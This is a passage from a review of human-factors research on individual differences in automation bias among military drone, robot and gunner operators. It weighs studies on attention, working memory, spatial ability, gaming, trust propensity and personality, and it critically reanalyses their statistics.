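With about 12 students per aid, one or two unusual students can change the results. The analysis also divided students by spatial ability, which made eight groups of at most five students, including two groups with only one. The published averages and F values are consistent with an analysis that weights all eight groups equally, which would give those two students a quarter of the total weight. One of them found every hostile target on all three drives.

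The interaction is 51 percentage points if each group counts equally, but only 25 if each student does. In the second case, low scorers lead high scorers by 13 points with the false-alarm-prone aid and trail them by 12 with the miss-prone one. Chen and Terrence had a good reason to adjust for spatial ability, since most high scorers on attention had high spatial ability in one half of the experiment and low spatial ability in the other. But the adjustment is fragile because it depends on single individuals. Among the 12 students with lower spatial ability, where every group had at least two members, the pattern is the same. Low scorers found 66% and high scorers 38% with the false-alarm-prone aid, compared with 48% and 57% with the miss-prone one. This is somewhat reassuring, but the sample is too small to establish much.

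The questionnaire is another weakness, because it records what people believe about their attention. It has some validity, since its developers, Derryberry and Reed, found that high scorers resisted distraction better on a laboratory task. But in the Army team's own earlier experiments, scores were only weakly related to multitasking performance. Someone who claims to multitask well may simply be confident, and confidence alone could lead a gunner to ignore an aid. Chen and Terrence take this possibility seriously, citing research by Lee and Moray which found that operators switch to manual control when their self-confidence exceeds their trust in the automation.

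High and low scorers did not differ significantly in how much they said they trusted the aid, even though they used it differently. The attention account predicts this, but an explanation based on confidence would also fit, so the result does not show which is correct. It does suggest that a trust questionnaire would have been a poor way to identify the students who over-relied on the aid.

A more serious problem is that nobody drove without an aid. The miss-prone aid marked only two targets in ten, so people using it worked almost unaided. Low scorers may have done badly simply because they find it hard to search terrain, run a robot and answer questions at once. They did not just wait for alerts, or they would have found 20% of the targets instead of 40 to 60%. If they found both of the marked targets, they also found about 37% of the unmarked ones, against 52% for high scorers. That gap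 could come from over-reliance or from overload, and only a comparison with unaided drives can separate the two. Chen and Terrence included unaided drives in an experiment published in 2007. The gap between people with high and low attentional control seemed to narrow when they received a perfect aid, which suggests that part of the gap reflects ability to cope without help.

The workload trend has the same ambiguity. If everyone found the marked targets, low scorers with the miss-prone aid found about half of the unmarked targets while watching video but only a quarter while steering by joystick. High scorers stayed between 50% and 55% throughout. Limited attention should produce this pattern, but Chen and Terrence had only 12 people to compare, found no significant difference, and say the trend needs further research.

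The experiment also provides little evidence about commission errors, because its results count targets found rather than shots at the wrong thing, and a false alert took up only some of a student's time. Both aids were poor. Chen and Terrence cite a review in which Wickens and Dixon found that an aid less than about 70% reliable was worse than no aid, so ignoring a 60% reliable aid is more defensible than ignoring a good one.

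### What later studies repeated

Counting publications could easily overstate the support for this finding, because the 2009 journal article on the interaction reports the same experiment as the 2008 Army report. Chen (2011) discusses the experiment again in *Individual Differences In Human-Robot Interaction In A Military Multitasking Environment*, as part of a series of three gunner experiments. Chen concludes that attentional control significantly affected how people dealt with unreliable aids, while spatial ability consistently predicted how well they found targets.

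In *Effects Of Unreliable Automation And Individual Differences On Supervisory Control*, Chen, Barnes and Kenny (2011) had operators manage four ground robots with help from RoboLeader, a software agent that coordinated the robots and changed their routes as the mission developed. The experimenters made RoboLeader's recommendations prone to either false alarms or misses, and either 60% or 90% reliable. The type of error affected the tasks that required visual scanning, such as detecting targets and editing routes. Attentional control affected overall multitasking, but mainly the secondary tasks of communicating and monitoring gauges.

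This supports the broad idea that people with poor attentional control struggle to do several tasks at once. It offers less support for the narrower claim about aids, because Chen and colleagues do not report the interaction between attentional control and type of error among their main results. Neglecting a gauge is also different from accepting bad advice. An operator who neglects the gauges to concentrate on the main task may check RoboLeader's routes as carefully as anyone.

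If operators with poor attentional control rely on automation to save effort, they should also choose more of it when they can. Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Calibrating Adaptable Automation to Individuals*, using the same attentional control scale. They first asked 303 undergraduates how much computer help they would want in an imaginary detection task with a 90% reliable computer. The quarter with the lowest attentional control wanted 67.5% on average and the quarter with the highest wanted 61.5%, a significant but small difference of about a third of a standard deviation.

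Thropp and colleagues then had 36 of these students distinguish short lines and tones from longer ones, with a choice of four levels of automation. Students with low attentional control scores spent 44% of their time letting the machine answer while they kept a veto, compared with 29% for high scorers, and 14% of their time working without the machine, compared with 30%. These differences were in the expected direction but could easily have arisen by chance, as the test of whether preferences depended on attentional control gave F(2,68) = 0.59. The abstract nevertheless states that attentional control was inversely proportional to the preferred level of automation, a claim supported only by the small difference in the questionnaire.

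A preference for automation would not be evidence of bias in any case, because the machine was accurate. In a second experiment, Thropp and colleagues assigned 32 other students to a fixed level of automation. Students who saw the machine's answer first and could veto it distinguished targets better (a d′ of 2.27) than those who answered first and then saw its suggestion (1.77), and attentional control made no significant difference in either group. A machine that is right 90% of the time on both targets and non-targets has a d′ of about 2.56, so the students with a veto would have done slightly better if they had never used it.

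High scorers also seemed to take this machine's advice into account. They were more reluctant than low scorers to call something a target when they answered alone, but that difference disappeared once they had seen the machine's answers. This does not fit the idea that people with high attentional control simply ignore aids. Perhaps they ignore an aid that is 60% reliable and follow one that is 90% reliable, which would be good judgment. The link between attentional control and handling several tasks at once has held up fairly well in the Army's simulations. The claim that low scorers over-rely on miss-prone aids while high scorers dismiss false-alarm-prone ones still depends on the original 24 students.

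### Working memory and wrong advice

Working memory could matter even when an operator has only one task. To catch a wrong recommendation, the operator has to hold it in mind, work out an answer from the raw information and compare the two. Catching the error is harder when the aid gives a finished decision than when it only organizes the information. Researchers say an aid that does more of the work has a higher degree of automation.

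Rovira, Pak and McLaughlin examined this with aids that were sometimes wrong in *Effects of individual differences in working memory on performance and trust* (2016), from catlab, a research group at Clemson University. Higher degrees of automation improved performance when the aid was right and worsened it when the aid was wrong. Both effects were stronger in people with lower working memory, who also reported more trust in the automation. Unlike the gunner experiment, this one links working memory directly to the harm done by wrong advice.

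Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues (2012), in *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, looked for a biological cause of individual differences in automation bias. The DBH gene regulates an enzyme that converts dopamine into norepinephrine. Both chemicals affect the prefrontal cortex, which is important for working memory, and low enzyme activity leaves more dopamine relative to norepinephrine. Earlier studies had linked the gene to performance on simple memory tasks. From 795 people with known genotypes, the researchers chose 50 whose variants produce low enzyme activity and 50 whose variants produce high activity.

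All 100 participants played a simulated command task. A map showed three enemy units, six friendly artillery units, three battalions and a headquarters. Participants had ten seconds to pick the most dangerous enemy unit and the right artillery unit to engage it. An aid recommended a pair, and participants could click an information button to see the relevant distances. They completed 50 trials without the aid, 50 with an aid that was always right and 200 with an aid that was wrong on 40 trials. They knew that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable.

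| Correct decisions | Low enzyme activity | High enzyme activity |
|---|---|---|
| Without the aid | 83.9% | 82.5% |
| 80% reliable aid, right advice | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| 80% reliable aid, wrong advice | 86.5% | 75.4% |

The groups performed almost identically except when the advice was wrong. On those trials, people with high enzyme activity did 7 points worse than they had unaided, while people with low activity did nearly 3 points better. Practice may have helped both groups a little, because the unaided trials came first. This is still a much cleaner measure of automation bias than the gunner experiment, because it includes an unaided baseline and 40 pieces of wrong advice per person.

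Both groups rarely clicked for more information when the advice was right. When it was wrong, the low-activity group checked more than twice as often as the high-activity group. Participants didn't know in advance which trials contained wrong advice, so those who checked more on those trials must usually have already noticed something odd on the map. They therefore probably avoided errors by spotting mismatches quickly rather than by being generally cautious. If so, ordering other operators to check more often would add work without giving them the same skill.

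The gene would still be a poor selection tool. The reported statistics imply that the low-activity group outperformed the high-activity group by about 0.73 standard deviations on wrong-advice trials. If scores follow a normal curve, a randomly chosen person from the first group would outperform one from the second about 70% of the time. The groups also came from the genetic extremes, so the gene would predict less among ordinary recruits, many of whom fall in between. Some of the statistics also look unreliable. The paper reports an F value of 62.7 for decision time with a p-value of 0.01, but an F value that large should have a p-value far below 0.0001.

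Parasuraman and colleagues say that the result needs replication, preferably in larger samples, before anyone considers it for selection or training. They note that links between cognitive abilities and another dopamine gene, COMT, turned out to be weak and inconsistent when researchers pooled the studies. They had no working memory scores for their 100 participants, so the experiment could not test their preferred interpretation, that the gene affects automation bias through working memory.

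### Attention tests in place of questionnaires

Even direct tests of working memory measure both storage and attention, because people must remember items while doing something else. Pak, McLaughlin and Engle (2023) argue in *The Relevance of Attention Control, Not Working Memory, in Human Factors* that this mixture makes correlations with working memory hard to interpret, and that attentional control (which they call "attention control") may be the better predictor of complex performance. Timed tests can measure attentional control without self-ratings. In a typical test, a person reports which way an arrow points while its position on the screen suggests the opposite answer.

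*The Role of Attention Control in Automation Performance* (Textor, 2023) compared attention control and working memory in two studies. In the first, people with better working memory made more accurate decisions when the aid organized information, but not when it recommended a decision. Textor's explanation is that the recommendations disproportionately helped people with lower attention control, which closed the gap. In most conditions of the second study, attention control and working memory together predicted accuracy better than working memory alone.

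In a later study from the same line of research, Textor, Pak and colleagues (2026) had people do a targeting task either manually or with one of the two kinds of aid. According to catlab's summary, they found that decision aids reduced the demand on working memory only when the aids were reliable. This fits the 2016 finding reasonably well, since people with less working memory lose their support when the advice fails. Attention control predicted performance at every level of automation.

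That makes attention control useful for predicting who will do well, but does not show that it predicts automation bias. Someone with excellent attention may be more accurate with a working aid, a broken aid or no aid, all for the same reason. Textor and colleagues also describe mixed findings in earlier work on how automation supports cognition, and suggest testing whether their results hold for systems more flexible than the constrained aid they used.

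Cognitive ability may matter most after an aid has failed. In another study that catlab summarizes, Ku, McLaughlin and colleagues tested the working memory, attention control and fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) of 111 people. Participants then did arithmetic while monitoring an automated memory aid whose reliability fell from 100% to 65% and later returned to 100%. Trust fell by similar amounts at every level of ability. People with better working memory and higher fluid intelligence regained more trust once the aid recovered, and those with high attention control adjusted their trust more closely to the aid's whole record.

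This complicates the 2016 finding that people with lower working memory trust automation more. They may trust it more at first but regain trust more slowly after it fails, which would make them prone to over-reliance before a failure and under-reliance afterward. Ku and colleagues also found that people with lower working memory were more inclined to see automation as either perfect or useless, which could produce both errors. However, Ku and colleagues measured trust rather than reliance.

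Pak, McLaughlin, Rovira and Engle (2026) measured behavior by giving 398 undergraduates 30 quiz questions. For each question, students could answer alone, consult a chatbot or accept an answer that an AI had already generated. Students with higher fluid intelligence consulted the chatbot more but accepted the ready-made answer less often. With a moderately reliable AI, consistent differences between students accounted for 41% of the variation in consulting it and 48% of the variation in accepting its answer outright. These figures come from one quiz, so they do not show whether the differences would last for months. Most of the remaining variation came from the same student making different choices on different questions, and students asked for help mainly when they felt they knew little about the topic.

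## Spatial ability and video-game experience

Checking an aid takes less attention if the gunner can quickly match an outline on the screen to a vehicle seen from another angle, or a point in the camera view to a place on the map. Both tasks draw on spatial ability. Many video games give people practice at similar tasks, so researchers often study spatial ability and gaming together. If either one predicted automation bias, a service could screen operators with a three-minute spatial test or a question about gaming on a form.

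### How researchers measure them

Wright, Chen and colleagues (2013) used two tests of spatial ability in *The Effects of Level of Autonomy on Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-Robot Control*. The Cube Comparison Test gives people three minutes to judge whether each of 21 pairs shows the same cube rotated. The score is the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones. The Spatial Orientation Test has 32 questions about directions from an imagined position. Its score is the average response time divided by the number of correct answers, so lower is better. Other researchers use the Hidden Patterns Test, in which people look for a simple figure inside more complicated line drawings.

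Researchers usually measure gaming experience by asking participants about it, but their questions differ. Wright and colleagues asked how often people played and which games. They classed as frequent action gamers the 13 of their 30 participants who played fast games, such as shooters or racing games, at least weekly. Clare (2013), in *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles*, counted anyone who played any computer or video game at least weekly. Schuster, Fincannon and colleagues, in *The Role of Spatial Ability in the Relationship Between Video Game Experience*, had people rate their familiarity with games from 1 to 6, and even "seeing" games counted as experience.

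None of these questions measures how well someone plays or how much they have played over a lifetime. A recruit who spent twenty hours a week on shooters until last year could count as a nongamer, while one who plays a soccer video game every Sunday could count as a gamer. Misclassifying people this way usually makes real differences look smaller. If gamers outscore nongamers by an average of 10 points, but a fifth of the people in each group belong in the other, the group averages will differ by only 6 points. Applicants could also lie about gaming, whereas a high score on a timed cube test is much harder to fake.

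### What spatial ability predicts

In the Army's gunner experiments, people with higher spatial ability usually found more targets. Chen, Barnes and Qu (2011), in *RoboLeader*, describe their first experiment with RoboLeader, a software agent that coordinates a team of robots. People with higher spatial ability again detected more targets, and they scanned the robots' video faster. Chen and colleagues also cite Lathan and Tracey, who found that people with higher spatial ability steered a robot through a maze faster and with fewer errors, and suggested selecting robot operators for spatial ability.

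The link did not always appear, however. In the 2011 experiment itself, 28 people used four ground robots to trap a moving truck while watching the robots' video for armed insurgents. Spatial ability made no significant difference to either task. Chen and colleagues suspect that the truck was too easy to catch, since it moved at about 3 miles per hour. That could explain the result for trapping the truck but not for spotting insurgents, since people found only 61% to 64% of the insurgents.

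Spatial ability may also affect which alerts people prefer. In one of Chen and Terrence's gunner experiments, spatial ability correlated at 0.507 with a preference for tactile cues (vibrations around the waist) over on-screen visual ones. This fairly strong correlation could help a designer decide whether to let gunners choose their own alerts. But the preference is not a sign of automation bias, because people can prefer vibrations and still check every alert carefully.

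In a study by Wright and colleagues, 30 civilians each acted as a vehicle commander in three simulated missions. Each commander supervised a convoy made up of a drone, a ground robot and the commander's own vehicle, while watching camera views in every direction for armed people and vehicles. In one mission, the commander managed the convoy without help. In another, an automated assistant called RoboLeader kept the vehicles the right distance apart. In the most automated mission, RoboLeader also suggested new routes, which the commander could accept or reject.

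People detected 54.6% of the targets without RoboLeader, 65.3% with partial automation and 63.5% with the most automation. People with low scores on the orientation test improved with each increase in automation, but high scorers improved most with partial automation, then fell back to about the low scorers' level with the most automation. Since the average for all 30 people fell by 1.8 percentage points between partial and the most automation while the low scorers' average rose slightly, the average for the 15 high scorers must have fallen by more than 3.6 points.

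Automation also narrowed the gap in situation awareness, meaning how well people knew what was happening around them, between high and low scorers on the orientation test. Without RoboLeader, high scorers answered 84% of the questions about the mission correctly and low scorers 57%. With RoboLeader, the low scorers nearly caught up, while the high scorers, who had little room to improve, did not. Each mission had five questions, so the original gap was a little over one question per person.

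This pattern appeared with only one of the two spatial tests. When Wright and colleagues divided the same people by their cube scores, they found no sign of it for target detection (p = 0.88) or situation awareness (p = 0.67). The orientation test may be closer to the real task, because a commander must relate a map to cameras facing in several directions. But Wright and colleagues tested several traits against several outcomes, and the two significant results had p-values of about 0.03, so chance is also a reasonable explanation. *Effects Of Individual Differences On Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Robot Control* (Chen, Quinn and colleagues, 2013) describes the same pattern in situation awareness, but its convoy, missions and research team match those of Wright and colleagues so closely that it is almost certainly the same experiment and not a replication.

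### Skill or bias

The high scorers' decline may reflect a loss of interest once they had less to do, rather than automation bias, though Wright and colleagues do raise the possibility of complacency. RoboLeader managed the convoy, but people always looked for targets themselves. To test for bias, Wright and colleagues would have needed RoboLeader to suggest some bad routes, and a record of who accepted them. Scores on their trust and usability questionnaire don't support a difference in bias either, since they were unrelated to spatial ability, attentional control or gaming.

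The eye-tracking data also look more like a difference in skill. People with low cube scores looked at the rear cameras more often than people with high scores, but the two groups detected about the same share of targets. The low scorers seem to have needed more looks to get as much out of the evidence, but they did not neglect it.

A gunner who is less skilled at identifying vehicles could make more errors with an aid than a more skilled gunner, even if wrong labels affect both equally. Suppose a gunner with low spatial ability misidentifies 40% of vehicles without a label and 55% of equally difficult vehicles with a wrong label, while a gunner with high spatial ability misidentifies 20% and 35%. Wrong labels add 15 percentage points to both gunners' error rates, so the gap between them comes entirely from how well they identify vehicles.

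If people with low spatial ability switched to the aid's answer more often, that would not show bias either, because less accurate people have better reason to switch. None of these Army experiments compared how much each person used the aid with how much that person's accuracy justified.

The cause of a wrong shot matters less when choosing gunners than when helping those already in the job. A spatial test may be worth giving to candidates because it predicts who finds targets. A serving gunner who can't match an outline to a vehicle needs a better display or more practice at recognizing vehicles. Teaching that gunner about over-trusting machines could even make things worse by discouraging use of an aid that is usually right.

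### The case for gamers

The evidence that gamers make good drone and robot operators is reasonably broad. Chen and colleagues cite a US Air Force study by McKinley and colleagues, in which frequent gamers outperformed infrequent gamers on unmanned-aircraft tasks and sometimes did as well as experienced pilots. Wright and colleagues cite the same research as evidence that gamers track moving targets better. In *Gaming experience predicts UAS operator performance and workload*, 49 people each flew nine simulated search-and-rescue missions. Those with more gaming experience did better on several measures and reported a lower workload.

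In *Video Game Experience And Gender As Predictors Of Performance And Stress*, Lin, Wohleber and colleagues (2015) tested 101 people who supervised several simulated drones for an hour. People with more gaming expertise did better on a demanding surveillance task. They were also more engaged and less distressed, which could matter on a long shift.

In Chen and colleagues' truck chase, frequent gamers trapped the truck 70% of the time and infrequent gamers 43%. This comparison can't show that gamers use an aid better, because it comes from the condition in which people directed the robots without RoboLeader's help. Chen and colleagues also call the difference significant, but the percentages match 14 of 20 frequent gamers and 3 of 7 infrequent ones, and a standard chi-square test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.20.

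Gamers had better situation awareness in that experiment, as did action gamers in Wright and colleagues' convoy experiment. Eye tracking suggests that one reason is that the action gamers looked at the drone's view, in a corner of the screen, more than other people did and kept checking it at every level of automation. A habit of looking at several sources could help an operator catch a wrong label, since the evidence against the label is often elsewhere on the screen. However, nobody in the convoy experiment received wrong labels.

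SpaceWar's *Do video game players make the best unmanned pilots* reports that Jacqueline Wheatcroft and colleagues compared how confident gamers, professional pilots and others were in their decisions when supervising unmanned aircraft. The gamers were less overconfident, and their confidence matched their accuracy about equally well whether or not a decision was dangerous. This is useful when an operator has to decide whether to overrule an aid. But every group, including the gamers, was more confident in decisions that the aircraft's automation controlled than in those where the operator stepped in. That extra confidence is justified only if the automation was also right more often.

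### Whether gamers trust automation too much

Gamers may be good operators and still rely too heavily on automation. In *Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Clare, Cummings and Repenning (2015) conclude that frequent gamers tend to overtrust automation. They also report that gamers encouraged to trust it less performed 10% better than those encouraged to trust it more. Clare's doctoral thesis describes the experiment in detail.

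The participants were 48 students and researchers at MIT, 35 men and 13 women, of whom only five had served in the military. Each supervised four simulated unmanned vehicles in two 20-minute missions. The vehicles searched an area, tracked the targets they found and, when the rules allowed, destroyed hostile ones. An automated scheduler assigned tasks to the vehicles. Participants could add search tasks and ask for a new plan, but could not assign a task to a particular vehicle.

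The scheduler was good but not optimal. Someone who accepted all its plans would have searched 56.2% of the area, while the average participant searched 63.0% by intervening. Most people could therefore gain from overruling it, and intervening too rarely would count as over-reliance.

Clare tried to change people's trust in the scheduler before the missions with a short passage of comments from earlier users, a technique psychologists call priming. A third of the participants read favorable comments, such as "The system is easy to use and intuitive to work with." Another third read critical ones, such as "The automated scheduler makes some obviously poor decisions." The rest read no comments. During the missions, participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 every two minutes, and afterward they filled in a 12-question trust survey. The main measure of performance was the share of the area they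 searched.

The favorable passage raised trust, but the critical one did not lower it significantly compared with reading nothing. Neither passage changed how much of the area the 48 participants searched on average (p = 0.98). The 10% result appeared only when Clare separately analyzed the 18 people who played games at least weekly. The table compares the two groups who read a passage. The thesis gives the figures for all participants and for gamers, and the figures for nongamers can be calculated from these.

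| Passage | All participants | Gamers | Nongamers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical of the scheduler | 62.9% (16 people) | 66.0% (5 people) | about 61.5% (11 people) |
| Favorable to the scheduler | 62.4% (16 people) | 59.6% (6 people) | about 64.1% (10 people) |

The well-known 10% is a difference of 6.4 percentage points between gamers who read criticism and gamers who read praise, in groups of five and six people. Its p-value was 0.086, above the usual 0.05 threshold. Even that value is too low, because Clare's tests on these gamers treat each person's two missions as if two different people had flown them. Neither group differed significantly from the seven gamers who read nothing, so it is not clear whether criticism helped or praise did harm. Among nongamers, the difference was in the opposite direction, but small and not significant.

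There is some behavioral evidence as well. Gamers who read the critical passage asked for new plans more often and added more search tasks than gamers who read the favorable one, as one would expect if the critical passage had made them less willing to rely on the scheduler. The passages also changed nongamers' trust ratings, but not their behavior. Clare suggests that gamers already knew how to manipulate automated characters and vehicles, so the critical passage prompted a habit that nongamers lacked. That may be right, but Clare proposed this explanation after seeing the results.

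The claim that gamers overtrust automation is even weaker. The correlation between gaming and trust ratings was only 0.216, which accounts for less than 5% of the variation. The reported p-value of 0.037 again depends on counting missions instead of people. For 48 people, a correlation of that size would have a p-value of about 0.14. Gamers started with higher trust than nongamers, but their trust fell to the nongamers' level during the mission, so they seem to have learned from experience.

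Gaming also had almost no correlation with the share of the area searched (0.008). If gamers trusted the scheduler too much, something else must have made up for it, perhaps their speed, since they spent less time evaluating plans and using the interface. They also clicked the mouse 11% less than nongamers, which Clare sees as a possible sign that they left too much to the scheduler, but it could equally mean that they worked efficiently.

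Other research is mixed. Lin and colleagues' 2015 experiment supports Clare to some extent, since gamers trusted the automation more when conditions were demanding. But Lin, Matthews and colleagues (2016) found that people with more gaming expertise relied less on an aid with low reliability, which is the opposite of automation bias. The two findings are compatible if gamers trust automation when they are busy but notice sooner than others when it is poor. A researcher could test this by giving the same gamers a good aid and a bad one and counting how much right and wrong advice they followed from each.

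In the priming experiment, participants destroyed a friendly target or broke the rules about when to fire in 14 of the 96 missions. People who had read the critical passage flew 11 of those 14, which was about a third of their missions, compared with 5% for everyone else. They were also slower to answer some messages during missions. Clare's preferred explanation is that they had less attention to spare and so missed or misunderstood the rules. If so, making gunners more skeptical of one aid may distract them and lead to worse mistakes elsewhere.

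The effect of the passages had also faded by the end of the session, when the trust survey showed no significant difference between the groups. Clare measured how often people improved on a scheduler's mediocre plan, which is quite unlike a gunner's task of deciding whether a particular label from a target recognition aid is wrong. A service should not reject gamers or give them special warnings on the basis of this experiment.

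### Does gaming build the abilities?

Because gamers choose to play, their better results don't show that games improved their abilities. If games do improve them, a military service could train anyone by having them play. If not, gaming experience is only a rough indicator of abilities that a test could measure directly.

Schuster and colleagues tried to explain why gamers plan better routes for robots. They had 60 pairs of students scout a scale model of a town, with one student controlling a ground robot and the other a drone. Among the ground-robot operators, familiarity with games correlated at 0.42 with the quality of the team's routes and at 0.45 with spatial ability. Spatial ability correlated at 0.55 with route quality. When the researchers controlled for spatial ability, the effect of gaming fell by half and was no longer significant. Among the drone operators, neither gaming nor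 spatial ability significantly predicted route quality, perhaps because restrictions on where the drone could fly left them fewer choices.

Schuster and colleagues take this as support for the idea that games improve spatial ability, which then improves route planning. But the same correlations would appear if people with good spatial ability were drawn to games and also planned better routes. Spatial ability alone accounted for about 30% of the variation in the ground-robot teams' routes, and adding gaming experience raised that to only 34%. A service that already uses a good spatial test to select operators would therefore learn little more by asking about games.

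Experiments can separate the two explanations by randomly assigning people to play. Schuster and colleagues cite several older experiments in which spatial or attention scores improved after people practiced a game. Larger reviews disagree about how general the benefit is. *Video Game Training Does Not Enhance Cognitive Ability* (Sala, Tatlidil and Gobet, 2018) pooled hundreds of results and found small or no effects overall and no evidence that playing games improves cognitive ability. A review of action games by Bediou and colleagues, published the same year, found that training raised scores by about a third of a standard deviation, with the clearest gains in attention and spatial skills. Their 2023 update gave a similar figure.

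The reviews disagree partly because Sala and colleagues included many kinds of game, while Bediou and colleagues looked only at action games and compared them with other commercial games. Bediou and colleagues also warned that journals' preference for positive results had probably inflated their estimate. Both reviews are consistent with a modest benefit from action games. In Bediou and colleagues' 2018 review, however, habitual players scored about half a standard deviation higher than nonplayers, a larger difference than training produced, so some of the difference between gamers and others probably exists before they start playing. The reviews also measured scores on cognitive tests, so even if they showed that shooters improve attention, they would not show that shooters teach players to notice a wrong label.

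Gender also complicates the comparison, because men in these samples tend to play more video games than women. In the truck chase, 25 of the 28 participants were men, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about women. Lin and colleagues found in 2015 that women were at no disadvantage after accounting for gaming experience, and the same adjustment removed nearly all the differences between men and women in the search-and-rescue study. A military service that compared men and women without asking about games could therefore mistake a difference in experience for one in aptitude. But selecting people for gaming experience would exclude many women simply because they had spent their time on other things.

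## Trust propensity, personality and beliefs about machines

Two gunners with the same attention, spatial ability and gaming experience may still treat a new target recognition aid differently at first, because one expects machines to work and the other does not. This general expectation, called trust propensity, exists before either gunner uses the aid, whereas trust in the aid itself can change each time it labels a target. A propensity score is useful for selecting operators only if propensity still affects their decisions after weeks of practice, especially when the aid is wrong.

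### How a first impression fades or persists

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, describe three routes to trust: reasoning from evidence, analogy with other things of the same kind, and feeling. A gunner who is new to an aid has no evidence about it, so trust depends mostly on analogy and feeling. This is when propensity is most likely to affect trust.

Suppose one gunner expects the aid to be right 95% of the time and another expects 65%. Each holds that expectation as firmly as if they had already seen 20 labels. The aid is actually right 80% of the time. If both learn the truth about every label and weigh it fairly, then for each of them:

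**estimated accuracy = (20 × expected accuracy + correct labels seen) / (20 + labels seen)**

The gunners' estimates start 30 percentage points apart. The gap narrows to 15 points after 20 labels (87.5% and 72.5%) and to 5 points after 100 labels (82.5% and 77.5%). Trust propensity would affect use on the first day but have little effect after that.

The gap can last if propensity also affects what the gunners learn. A trusting gunner who accepts labels without looking may overlook half of the aid's errors, and would then credit it with about 90% accuracy however long they used it. A distrustful gunner who switches the aid off learns nothing more about it and keeps their low opinion. The two may also interpret the same error differently, with one blaming the dust and the other the software. Combat makes all of this more likely, because often nobody tells the gunner afterward which labels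 were right.

### The luggage-screening experiment

Merritt and Ilgen (2008) tested how propensity and experience combine. In their simulation, 255 students searched X-ray images of luggage for weapons with the help of an automated detector. Students' perceptions of the detector explained 52% of the variation in trust beyond what its actual characteristics explained. Students' answers to six trust questions mostly reflected their disposition before the task, but their answers to the same questions afterward reflected their history with the detector.

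*The Effects of Person and Machine Characteristics on Operator Use and Monitoring* (Drzakowski, 2005), a master's thesis that Merritt wrote under an earlier name, describes what is probably the same experiment in more detail. The 253 students earned 100 points for finding a gun or knife, lost 100 for missing one, and competed for a $50 prize. Some had a detector that was right 85% of the time, and others had one that was right 65% of the time. Few chose to use the detector at first, so Drzakowski made it compulsory for about half the students.

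Trust propensity behaved much as the fading account predicts. Drzakowski measured it with a questionnaire on complacency toward automation. Scores correlated at 0.23 with trust in the detector before the 20-minute task, but hardly at all with trust afterward. Students who trusted the detector more before the task tended to use it more when they had the choice (a standardized coefficient of 0.32). These results call for caution because the thesis's figures show higher initial trust among students who had heard that their detector was the worse one, so either the instructions backfired or somebody swapped the labels.

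*Changes in Trust in Automation (TIA) after performing a visual search task* found, in contrast, that the relationship between propensity and trust did not weaken over the experiment. Participants also lost trust in an automated system as they used it, and those with a higher propensity trusted it more on average. Whether the relationship fades may depend on how clearly a task reveals the aid's accuracy. Drzakowski's students received feedback as they worked, which should have helped them correct their first impressions.

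### The perfect automation schema

Some people expect a machine to be nearly flawless and conclude from a single error that it is worthless. Psychologists call this belief the perfect automation schema. Merritt and colleagues (2015) developed a questionnaire for its two parts, high expectations and all-or-none thinking. *An Investigation of Aptitude Requirements for Human Operators in Human-Automation Interaction* (Brady, Shermadou and colleagues, 2020), a review for the US Air Force, describes the questionnaire. People with high expectations agree with statements such as "Automated systems have 100% perfect performance." People prone to all-or-none thinking agree that "If an automated system makes an error, then it is broken."

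High expectations of automation and all-or-none thinking about it predict trust differently. According to Brady and colleagues, the 2015 research found that all-or-none thinkers trusted an aid more at first and then lost trust more steeply when it made errors. Lyons and Guznov (2019) studied fighter pilots' trust in a system that automatically keeps an aircraft from hitting the ground. High expectations predicted trust, but all-or-none thinking did not. These results are compatible if all-or-none thinking matters mainly after an operator has seen the machine fail.

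The claim about higher initial trust is less well supported. When Brady and colleagues pooled the available studies, high expectations correlated moderately with trust, but all-or-none thinking barely correlated with it. They also warn that the same authors conducted all of those studies.

High expectations combined with all-or-none thinking could lead a gunner to make opposite mistakes within a day. An aid that is right 90% of the time has an 88% chance of making at least one error in its first 20 labels. The gunner might accept every label in the morning, notice a mistake at noon and ignore the aid from then on. If the gunner is right 77% of the time alone, ignoring the aid would lower accuracy by 13 percentage points compared with accepting every label. A short test would show automation bias in the morning and algorithm aversion in the afternoon.

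In *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024), 130 people did a simulated surveillance task with an automated threat detector. The researchers sorted them by how their trust changed into three groups, which they named Bayesian decision makers, disbelievers and oscillators. Seven personal characteristics together predicted a person's group with 70% accuracy.

That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how large the groups were. If half the people belonged to one group, always guessing that group would be right 50% of the time. The researchers also started with 28 measures and kept the seven that differed between groups, so the prediction could be less accurate for new people.

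### Conscientiousness under pressure

Personality questionnaires usually cover five broad traits: conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness, neuroticism and openness. Conscientious people are organized, dependable and self-disciplined, so they might check an aid carefully. They might also insist on doing everything themselves.

Lin (2017), in *The Impact of Automation and Stress on Human Performance in UAV Operation*, examined both possibilities with 101 students, apparently the same people as in Lin and colleagues' 2015 study of gaming and stress. Each student managed four simulated drones for an hour. In the harder of two surveillance tasks, they had 20 seconds to decide whether an aid had correctly marked the hostile tanks in a blurred picture, and so whether to authorize a weapon release. Allied tanks differed from hostile ones only slightly in body width and barrel length. The aid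 was right 80% of the time. Some students had about 6 tasks a minute and the others about 14.

The table shows how conscientiousness correlated with the students' behavior. Lin defined reliance as the percentage of recommendations, right or wrong, that a student followed.

| Measure | Low workload | High workload |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance, counting symbols in images | −0.08 | −0.35 |
| Reliance, authorizing weapons | 0.06 | −0.37 |
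| Weapon tasks never opened | 0.11 | −0.29 |
| Accuracy, authorizing weapons | 0.15 | −0.21 |

Under high workload, more conscientious students followed the aid less and left fewer weapon tasks unopened. Only those three correlations are statistically significant. Lin interprets the lower reliance as under-reliance and suspects "a misplaced motivation to take control personally."

Lin's figures do not support Brady and colleagues' report that conscientious operators in this experiment were less accurate and missed more tasks. The conscientious students missed fewer tasks, and their lower accuracy could easily be due to chance, though with about 50 students in the high-workload group a moderate drop remains possible. Under high workload, extraversion (−0.34) and agreeableness (−0.35) correlated with lower reliance in the weapon task about as strongly as conscientiousness did, though Brady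 and colleagues call conscientiousness the only one of the five traits with such a link.

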